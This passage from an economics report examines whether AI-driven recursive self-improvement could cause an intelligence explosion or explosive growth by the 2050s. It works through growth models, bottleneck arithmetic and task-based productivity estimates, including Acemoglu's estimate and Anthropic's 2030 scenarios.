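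Tadepalli estimated a returns ratio for each kind of progress. The ratio must again be at least 1 to keep progress from slowing. For capability, he used METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a ratio of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, the ratio is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, so doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling required.

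He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this figure is the share of simulations in which an intelligence explosion occurs, not the probability of one. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

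The evidence on that rate conflicts. Tadepalli combines four sources. One finds that the computing power needed to run a model at a given level of performance falls 3.2-fold a year. Another finds that nearly all of the gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 depended on using more computing power, leaving only about 9% a year of improvement that works at any scale. His formula would give an efficiency ratio of 1.36 using the first source alone and 0.1 using the second alone.

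The capability estimate may be less secure than its ratio of 3.45 suggests, because it assumes that METR's tasks are a fair sample of AI research, and AI systems do worse on work that requires judgement. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, and including it would make an explosion harder. But the model doesn't allow for the full automation of research, or for AI becoming much better than people at choosing research directions, except as a gain in efficiency. Either could make an explosion easier. Improvement is continuous in Tadepalli's model, so an explosion always ends in a singularity, which Ord's minimum generation time would rule out.

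### Whether the loop has begun

Whether self-improvement has started depends partly on how people define it. Two researchers at METR (2026) note that some writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" whenever AI contributes to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that runs without people. By the loosest definition, self-improvement has begun, since AI already writes much of the code at the leading AI companies.

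The most detailed figures come from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. For this measure, staff divided the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the time people spend on it, as Tadepalli describes. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check how it classified particular tasks.

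These shares can't be converted directly into a speed-up. If the 26% is taken as the automated share in Tadepalli's model, which is generous for supervised work, even unlimited AI labour could only roughly double research output at his central elasticity. The rise from under 1% in six months may matter more than the 26% itself, because the limit on research output increases steeply as the share grows.

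OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reports that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Naam sees little sign of an intelligence explosion in OpenAI's data. But the slow growth he points to is measured at an 80% success rate, and whether AI research is accelerating depends partly on how much unreliability researchers can work around.

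Neither company's figures measure the strength of the whole loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by breaking the loop into links, such as the effect of better AI on research speed and the effect of faster research on AI quality. They estimate how strongly each link responds and multiply the results. If the product is below 1, each gain leads to a smaller one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), and the acceleration dies out. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

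This is probably the best overall assessment so far, but two of its authors, writing for METR about the July version, called its numerical estimates "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They know least about how much an increase in AI capability speeds up the improvement of algorithms. They considered several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, but found none of the evidence overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

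The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no obvious acceleration in overall progress since late 2024, but this doesn't mean the feedback is weak. In the example with *r* = 1.2, growth in the first year is 3.1-fold, compared with 2.7-fold for a plain exponential. Current measures of AI can't reliably detect a difference that small. Feedback could also already be making up for research getting harder, in which case steady progress would depend on AI continuing to contribute more.

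### How far improvement could go

Physics sets limits on any intelligence. Information can't travel faster than light, erasing it takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space can hold only so much of it. Genewein and colleagues add the limits of computational complexity. Some problems, such as playing chess perfectly, take too many steps for any realistic computer to solve exactly. But approximate solutions are often good enough, and chess programs far surpass people without playing perfectly. Nobody knows how many valuable problems have good approximations, and for many of them the only way to find out may be to try.

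The time physical experiments take is a more immediate constraint. Computers can't simulate living organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace every experiment, and some experiments take years. A superintelligence built in the late 2040s could therefore be far better than people at science but have had only a few years to run long experiments by 2056.

Progress could also level off well before any fundamental limit. Ord distinguishes the best possible intelligence from the best achievable with the energy of one star, with silicon chips, and with today's kind of neural network. Improvement could stall at any of these levels. It could also stall for lack of data about some parts of the world, or earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that started the process. Two intelligence explosions might therefore end at quite different levels. We cannot tell from these limits whether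 a superintelligence could cure ageing or build a working fusion plant, and no existing method can estimate how far above human level improvement would stop.

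## Growth theory and the long record of world growth

For most of recorded history, world output has grown faster and faster. The economist Angus Maddison spent decades reconstructing past national accounts and published his estimates in *The World Economy* (2001).

| Period | Average growth of world output per year |
|---|---|
| Year 1 to 1000 | 0.01% |
| 1000 to 1820 | 0.2% |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.9% |
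| 1870 to 1913 | 2.1% |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.9% |
| 1950 to 1973 | 4.9% |
| 1973 to 1998 | 3.0% |

For earlier periods, historians have little more than rough population estimates. By these estimates, the world's population grew from about 4 million around 10,000 BC, near the beginning of farming, to 170 million in the year 1, an average increase of 0.04% a year. Output probably grew at about the same rate, because most people lived near subsistence throughout.

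Anyone in 1750 who extrapolated from the previous seven centuries would have forecast growth of about 0.2% a year and missed the industrial revolution. Today's growth rate of 3% could be just as poor a guide to the next few decades, depending on why growth sped up in the past.

### Kremer, Hanson and Roodman

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained the acceleration through population. He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of thinking of something useful and that everyone can use the result, so technology *A* improves faster when there are more people. Better technology then feeds more people, and the population *p* grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. With a fixed amount of land, output is *Y* = *Ap*^*α*, where *α* is below 1, and income per person is *Ap*^(*α*−1). For that income to stay constant, *p*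 must grow 1/(1 − *α*) times as fast as *A*. If *A* grows at the rate *gp*, then

d*p*/d*t* = *cp*², where *c* = *g*/(1 − *α*)

The population's growth rate is *cp*, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate. This is the self-improvement equation with *r* = 2, and under it the population becomes infinite at a definite date.

Kremer found that population and its growth rate rose together from prehistory until about 1960. He also looked at regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, as his model predicts. However, four regions make a very small sample, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

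In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson modeled the same record as a series of periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years or so in the industrial era. (At today's growth rate of 3%, it doubles in 23 years.) Growth became about 250 times as fast with the move to farming and 60 times as fast with the move to industry. Another speedup of either size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought this might happen within a century, but he called the evidence weak because there have been so few transitions.

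In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman returned to continuous acceleration and added random shocks. He fitted his model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, then simulated many possible futures. On the median path, output reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be unstable over long periods, not as a literal prediction. In a version with limited natural resources, output could collapse as well as explode.

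The year 2047 is close to several of the survey dates for human-level AI, but it doesn't support them, because Roodman's data contain nothing about AI. A model of this kind would give a similar date even if computers did not exist.

### Poor data and the slowdown since the 1960s

Most figures for world output before about 1800 are an estimate of population multiplied by a guess at income per person. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the ancient figures are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated continuously or in a few jumps. This matters because forecasters could extrapolate a continuous trend to date the next acceleration, but would need some other reason to expect another jump.

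Growth accelerated even if the ancient data are set aside, rising from under 1% in the mid-nineteenth century to nearly 5% in the decades after 1950. But part of the increase after 1950 came from poorer countries adopting existing technology rather than inventing it. In the United States, which has been at or near the technological frontier for most of this time, growth has been roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026).

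The slowdown since the 1960s is harder to reconcile with continuous acceleration. World population was growing by about 2% a year in 1960 and has since risen from 3 billion to more than 8 billion. In Kremer's basic model, it should now be growing by over 5% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a similar population curve in the journal *Science* that reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

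Defenders of the theory reply that only one part of the mechanism stopped working. People with higher incomes began having fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model. On this account, more researchers still produce more ideas, but the number of researchers can no longer rise in step with output. This explains the slowdown reasonably well, but it also means fitting a curve to the whole record, as Roodman did, mixes a period when the feedback worked with one when it didn't.

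### How AI could restore the feedback

In standard growth theory, doubling both labour and capital doubles output, and better ideas raise it further. Today nobody can double labour at will. AI could remove that limit if it could do people's work, because companies can build chips and robots much faster than families can raise children. Extra output would then pay for more machines, which would produce more output and more ideas.

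A technical note by Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives the growth rate of a fully automated economy in one line:

*g* = *sq* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of output that people invest in new machines, *q* is the yearly output of one dollar's worth of machines, and *δ* is the share of machines that wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, start their model of the US economy with capital worth about 2.5 years of output, investment of 20% of output and depreciation of 5% a year. With those figures *q* is about 0.4 (1/2.5), and the formula gives growth of only 3% a year (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05).

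Full automation would therefore not produce explosive growth if machines replaced people but were no more productive than today's economy. Growth of 30% requires a *q* of 1.75 at the same investment rate, which means that machines produce output worth their own cost in about seven months. A *q* of 0.5 would also be enough if people invested 70% of output in machines. Rapid progress in computing makes a high *q* plausible for AI itself, but it is less obviously plausible for the power stations, factories and robots that a fully automated economy would also need. The note lists land, energy and materials as possible limits.

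Trammell and Korinek (2023) review many models of this kind in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. In a revised version, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, they conclude that automating all production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. Robotics is therefore more important than discussions of self-improving AI usually suggest. They also conclude that workers' share of income would plummet, but that wages could rise or fall, since a small share of a vastly larger output might still exceed what people earn today.

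In Korinek's 2024 model of an economy after AGI, growth exceeds 18% a year, according to Karger and colleagues. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour, but they acknowledge that regulatory, physical and alignment constraints make their forecast very uncertain. An 80% chance of such AI arriving in time would imply about a 40% chance of explosive growth by 2100, and a lower chance by the 2050s.

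Davidson and colleagues examine how close automated research could bring the economy to explosive growth before machines do all other work. In their model, higher output feeds back into research, and advances in one field help other fields, as when better software helps chip designers. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither would alone. This holds even with bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough.

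How much additional researchers would speed up progress is also uncertain. Standard models assume that every doubling of research labour speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. With the value of 0.6 for *λ* used in the previous section, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. No historical data cover an increase close to that size. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the assumption is implausible, because researchers can only divide a problem into so many useful parts. It still presents an explosion as probable after research has been automated, but concludes that the usual empirical case for one is weaker.

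### Bottlenecks, with a worked example

Suppose that output requires ten equally important tasks, and that *y*₁ to *y*₁₀ are the amounts of each that people get done. Economists often combine tasks with the formula

*Y* = [(*y*₁^*ρ* + *y*₂^*ρ* + … + *y*₁₀^*ρ*)/10]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If *σ* is 0.5, then *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes

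*Y* = 10/(1/*y*₁ + 1/*y*₂ + … + 1/*y*₁₀)

At the start, ten workers each do one task, and every *y* is 1, so output is 10/10 = 1. If AI then does nine of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, their terms become zero, and only the term for the last task is left.

If the other nine workers sit idle, *y*₁₀ is still 1 and output is 10/(1/1) = 10. If they all join the tenth worker and do the job equally well, *y*₁₀ rises to 10 and output is 10/(1/10) = 100. Making 90% of the tasks free therefore raises output tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second.

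For any automated share *a*, output rises by a factor of (1 − *a*)^(−*σ*/(1−*σ*)) if workers stay put and (1 − *a*)^(−1/(1−*σ*)) if they move. The second formula is also the limit on research output in Tadepalli's model of AI research. With 90% of the tasks free, the results depend heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay put | Workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
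| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Moving displaced workers to the remaining task always multiplies the result by another ten, because ten times as many people then work on it. In practice, they would need time to retrain and might never be as good at the new job, so the result would start near the figure in the first column and rise only part of the way to the figure in the second.

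Output that rises tenfold over thirty years grows by 8% a year, and a hundredfold rise requires 17% a year. Even with an elasticity of 0.3, the 27-fold increase means growth of nearly 12% a year. So bottlenecks alone don't keep growth close to its historical rate. A forecast of modest growth must also assume that AI will take over fewer tasks, take them over slowly, or remain expensive to run. The faster growth is temporary, though, because once the nine tasks are free, output can grow only as fast as people improve at the tenth.

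Real tasks are far from equal, and the gain from automating one depends on its share of costs. Jones and Tonetti apply the stay-put formula to software, which makes up about 2% of US output. Unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2% with an elasticity of 0.5, and by less with a lower one. They then suppose that AI does unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, to which they attribute a third of output. Output rises by a little under a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, rises by 50% with 0.5, and more than triples with 0.75.

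Those figures are for the case where the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, the same approach would give a gain in output of about 48% with an elasticity of 0.3 and 100% with 0.5. These gains are much larger but still far from explosive. On these assumptions, a superintelligence that could do any amount of mental work but no physical work would enrich the United States about as much as several decades of ordinary growth would. The calculation leaves out anything the superintelligence might invent, including better robots, and those inventions could be its most important effect.

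### Past automation and two simulated futures

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They found that bottlenecks could hold growth back as long as people had essential work to do, but explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones uses computers as a historical example of a bottleneck. A person today has access to about 100 million times as many transistors as a person in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. Although computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, people remain a bottleneck because they must still decide which matrix is worth inverting.

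Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much past automation contributed to US growth. They asked ChatGPT to list about 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". By this estimate, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating more tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened, even if the machines they already used had kept improving.

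This estimate is quite fragile. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's figure, the minimum difference between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the loss from stopping automation rises from 87% to 134% of productivity growth, meaning productivity would have fallen without automation.

They then simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer sector, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

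| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy becomes like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| By 2060 | Output per person 13% above its old trend | Output infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary, and an earlier draft put the gain by 2060 in the slow scenario at 19%. The fast scenario also starts with growth per person of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the long-run US rate, and growth explodes about forty years later. If the economy instead began to behave like the computer sector in 2026, the same path would put the explosion in the mid-2060s.

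The strength of the feedback in this model is a number called Φ, which the authors approximate as

Φ ≈ [*h* + *x*/(1 − *σ*)]/*g*

where *h* is how fast people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year), *x* is how fast the share of tasks that people still do is shrinking, and *g* is the growth rate of total output (3%). Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. With *σ* at 0.3, the slow scenario has an *x* of 1.7% a year and a Φ of about 1 (0.95 in the full calculation). The fast one has an *x* of 4% and a Φ of about 2.

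By this formula, growth eventually explodes if *x* exceeds 1.75%, barely above the historical estimate of 1.7%. Nobody can measure automation that precisely, especially by asking a chatbot, so we can't tell from past data whether the US economy is already on a path to an explosion. The answer hardly matters for the 2050s. Even below the threshold, with Φ at 0.95, growth in output per person would eventually reach 19% a year, but that would take far longer than thirty years.

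An explosion by the 2050s would require much faster automation. In a simplified version of the model, the time to a singularity is 1/[(Φ − 1)*g*ₚ], where *g*ₚ is the starting growth rate of output per person. Starting from 2%, a singularity within thirty years requires a Φ of about 2.7, which implies an *x* of just over 5%. Machines would then have to take over the remaining human tasks at three times the historical rate. The required rate is probably higher, because the simplified version gives 23 years for the fast scenario, while the full simulation gives about 40.

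Three times the historical rate may not be hard for AI to exceed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones allows. It was responding to a version of the paper in which growth reaches 13% by that year. The computer sector is a questionable upper limit because its record covers decades in which people had to write every program. That record can't show how fast machines take over tasks once they can learn most of them without a programmer. But 30% growth by 2040 also requires machines to take over much of the physical work within 14 years, and that would take an enormous number of robots.

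*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement over growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The two sides agree about the extremes. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines can do everything, while Trammell and Korinek's review finds that this is not certain when AI automates research alone. Between the extremes, they disagree mainly about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Korinek, Jones and colleagues have even built a model together, covering 2026 to 2030, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). It takes the future path of AI capability as an input, and in the mildest of its three scenarios AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

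### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) calculates the pace of automation from spending on AI, whereas most growth models use an assumed pace or one estimated from past data. It is an integrated assessment model, a type that climate economists use to connect emissions, temperatures and output.

*GATE* models a feedback loop between AI investment and economic output. Investment in chips and better algorithms determines effective compute, which developers split between training AI and running it. More training lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and more compute for running it provides more AI workers for those tasks. Output rises, and investors decide how much of it to reinvest in AI. The production part of the model includes bottlenecks like those in the worked example, so AI that can do only some of the tasks has a limited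 effect.

With the default settings, investment in AI rises far above what companies spend now and growth becomes explosive. These results depend on an assumed amount of effective compute at which AI can do every task, including physical ones. Cotra tried to estimate the same kind of threshold from biology, and the plausible values differed by a factor of more than a trillion. A high threshold delays explosive growth, which would never happen if some essential task always needed a person.

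Another problem with *GATE* is that its investors foresee the returns from automation and spend heavily in advance. Real companies have raised their spending enormously, but not to that extent. They may be underestimating AI, or they may know about delays and risks that the model leaves out. *GATE* is probably more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for its default dates. Epoch AI has published an interactive version in which anyone can change the assumptions.

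### Nordhaus's tests and what to measure

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked in economic data for signs of an approaching explosion in growth. He argued that the crucial question was how easily computers and software could replace other inputs. If they could do so easily, then well before a singularity, owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, the amount of capital per unit of output should rise at an increasing rate, and productivity growth should speed up.

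Most of his tests came out negative. A few of the measures were moving toward a singularity, but so slowly that it would be about a century away or more. His data end before the release of ChatGPT, and it isn't clear that anyone has repeated the full set of tests since.

Newer figures allow a rough check of one test. Jones and Tonetti report that capital's share of income in US private business was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. The share has clearly risen since 2000, but at that pace it would not reach 100% until about 2170. Most of the rise came before AI could do much useful work, and it may have other causes, such as weaker competition between companies. World growth is about 3% and shows no acceleration.

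Tests like these could miss the early stages of a growth explosion driven by AI. Nordhaus looked for gradual changes across the whole economy, but AI might first transform research or a few industries that make up a small share of output. Direct measures of work in those areas should change sooner.

| Quantity | Recent US value | Value that would point to an explosion by the 2050s |
|---|---|---|
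| Yearly fall in the share of tasks that people do | 1.7% | More than 5% |
| Capital's share of income | 42% | Rising by several points a year |
| Yearly output per dollar of capital | $0.40 | Towards $1.75, for growth of 30% at today's investment rate |

The elasticity of substitution between tasks matters at least as much as these, but nobody has measured it well. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but that is for capital and labour as a whole. Past data may also be a poor guide, because companies can reorganise their work around a cheap new input, as factories eventually did with electricity. If they did the same with AI, the elasticity would be higher over thirty years than over five.

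Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three quantities to measure in each research field: the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. These could differ greatly between software design and cancer treatment. In software, the least certain quantity may be how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run. In Tadepalli's simulations, none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an intelligence explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

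Growth statistics can't show whether machines will eventually be able to do every task. Jones and Tonetti simulated futures in which machines never take over the last 3% of tasks, in which they get ever closer to doing every task, and in which they eventually do them all. In the slow scenario, growth is indistinguishable in all three for the next 75 years. They say people seem likely to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, and playing professional sports. Better robots might take over some of this work, but even a superintelligence could not replace people where customers specifically want a person.

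## Task-by-task estimates of the gain to output

Growth models show what could happen if machines took over most work. Economists forecasting the next decade more often start with the tasks people do today. They estimate how many of those tasks AI will make cheaper, and by how much, and then add up the savings.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

Economists add up the gains from individual tasks using a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient, competitive economy, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total factor productivity (TFP) by the size of the gain multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. If contract review accounts for 1% of all costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. For small changes, the result doesn't depend on how easily people can replace one task with another.

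The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of the theorem to estimate AI's effect on the United States over ten years:

Gain in TFP = share of tasks AI affects × share of those worth automating × cost saving

For the first term, he used ratings by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, which implied that AI could substantially speed up about 20% of US work, measured by wages. The second came from a study of computer vision, which found that firms could profitably automate about 23% of the work AI could technically do. For the third, he averaged two studies, one of writers and one of customer-support agents, which gave a cut in labour costs of about 27%. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of such work, so the total cost falls by 15.4%.

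0.20 × 0.23 × 0.154 ≈ 0.007

Acemoglu's draft of April 2024 put the TFP gain at 0.71% over ten years, and the published paper puts it at 0.66%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. US TFP normally grows by about 1% a year, so ten years of AI would add about as much as eight or nine months of normal growth. He thought even this was probably too high, because the two studies covered tasks that are easy to learn, and his adjusted figure in the draft was below 0.55%. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, warned readers not to mistake 0.71% over a decade for 0.71 points a year, which it treated as plausible.

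The 23% is probably the weakest input. It was estimated for a different kind of AI, and it depends on what AI systems cost to build and run. Those costs have fallen very quickly, so the share of tasks worth automating should rise well within the estimate's ten-year period.

### How other economists reach larger figures

The formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate changes to each produce a large change in the result. The alternative values below are illustrative.

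| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Gain in TFP over ten years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| AI affects 40% of tasks instead of 20% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| 50% of those are worth automating instead of 23% | 1.5% | 0.15 |
| Costs fall by 30% instead of 15.4% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| All three | 6.0% | 0.6 |

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made such changes in 2024, using a broader measure of the tasks that GPT-4 could do with additional software and varying the assumptions about adoption and profitability. Karger and colleagues report the resulting estimate as 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Aghion and Bunel expected the gains to be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas.

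The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Its model lets industries that use little AI hold back the rest of the economy. In 2025 it estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to growth in labour productivity, or output per worker, in countries whose work is highly exposed to AI. Part of the difference arises because labour productivity rises by more than TFP. When TFP rises, firms invest in more equipment, which raises output per worker further. In a standard model, the total gain in labour productivity equals the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 60%, a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 points becomes a labour productivity gain of 0.4 to 1.0 points.

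In a 2023 report for the bank Goldman Sachs, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years and add about 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth. They counted both the savings on automated tasks and the output of displaced workers in new jobs. The University of Pennsylvania researchers who run the Penn Wharton Budget Model expect much smaller gains. They estimate that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075.

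| Estimate | What it measures | Points per year over about ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | US output | 0.15 |
| OECD, 2024 | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 0.5–1.3 |
| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity, highly exposed countries | 0.4–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | World output | 0.7 |
| Goldman Sachs | US labour productivity | 1.5 |

Penn Wharton's estimate of a 1.5% gain by 2035 is much closer to Acemoglu's figure than to Goldman Sachs', although Korinek and colleagues group it with Goldman Sachs' among the larger estimates. It is also the only one of these estimates that reaches the 2050s. In the Penn Wharton model, the boost from AI fades once firms have adopted it, leaving less than 0.04 percentage points of extra growth a year. Extending the other estimates to thirty years would require assuming that the boost does not fade. On that assumption,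 Goldman Sachs' 1.5 points a year would make US output about 56% higher than it would be without AI.

*From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion article by an Oxford researcher in the Korea Times, argues that AI-driven abundance is an illusion. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the US and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise output by "only" 20%. Spread over ten years, though, that gain would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the US rate. The 20% figure also assumes that customers want twice as many goods and legal services. If people kept buying everything in the same proportions, output would rise by about 11%.

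### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues published their model through Anthropic in September 2026. Its formula for TFP has the same structure as Acemoglu's, but with adoption in place of profitability. It multiplies labour's share of income (0.6) by the share of work AI affects, the share of that work for which people use AI, and the productivity gain, measured as a logarithm. In the middle scenario, TFP rises by about 3% (0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45).

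| US economy at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
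| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Output at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario produces almost exactly the same TFP gain as Acemoglu's estimate, but about four years before the end of his ten-year period. Output rises by more than twice as much as TFP in every scenario because firms also add capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI.

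In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work in the US economy by 2030, or about half of what cognitive workers did in 2025. The model's starting values imply that AI did about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026 (14% affected × 10% in use), so its share would have to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years. AI would also have to more than double productivity wherever people used it, do nine-tenths of its work alone, and create no new tasks for people. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the model, says this scenario would probably require both self-improving AI and rapid adoption.

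Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark cited the $44 trillion figure in October at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok. According to Financial Express, he said it sounded far-fetched but followed from the technology continuing to improve. The figure is not a prediction, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to any of the three scenarios. The extreme scenario needs both rapid improvement and rapid adoption, whereas Clark told NPR in September that AI would become very good but spread through the economy more slowly (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026).

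Anthropic sells AI, and it benefits if customers and investors believe that an economy of this size is achievable. It published the equations and inputs, so anyone can check how the figures follow from the assumptions. Acemoglu and other outside economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

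The company also asked 10,980 US adults about the model's main inputs. Of these, 3,259 answered all five questions, and their median answers implied output 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The implied gains for the middle half of respondents ranged from 3% to 19%. About 30% of those asked expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

### Wages and the share going to capital

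Hulten's theorem gives the size of the gain but not who receives it. When a machine takes over a task, everything employers used to pay people for that task goes to the machine's owner, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper. In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of all work and does three-quarters of this alone, so 9% of people's tasks move to machines. New tasks make up for a quarter of the loss. The remaining 6.75% lowers labour's share of income from 60% to about 56%. In the extreme scenario, it falls to 45%.

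A smaller share of a larger economy can still mean higher wages. In Korinek and colleagues' model, wages and the price of renting capital together absorb the whole productivity gain:

0.6 × change in wages + 0.4 × change in the rental price of capital ≈ gain in TFP

In the substantial scenario, where the gain is about 3.2%, wages would rise by 5.4% if firms could get all the chips and equipment they wanted without pushing up the rental price. In the model's main version, the rental price rises by 4.6%, which takes up 1.8 percentage points of the 3.2% gain, and wages rise by about 2%. The result depends heavily on the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each 1% rise in its rental price.

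| Elasticity of capital supply | Average wage, substantial scenario | Average wage, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3 (main version) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Unlimited | +5.6% | +30.1% |

These figures compare 2030 wages with what they would be without AI. Nobody has measured how capital supply would respond to AI. Firms have far more time to build data centres and power stations by the 2050s than by 2030, so forecasts for the 2050s should probably give more weight to the bottom row. But that row assumes that people still have plenty of work that machines can't do, and the effect on wages is much less certain in growth models with full automation.

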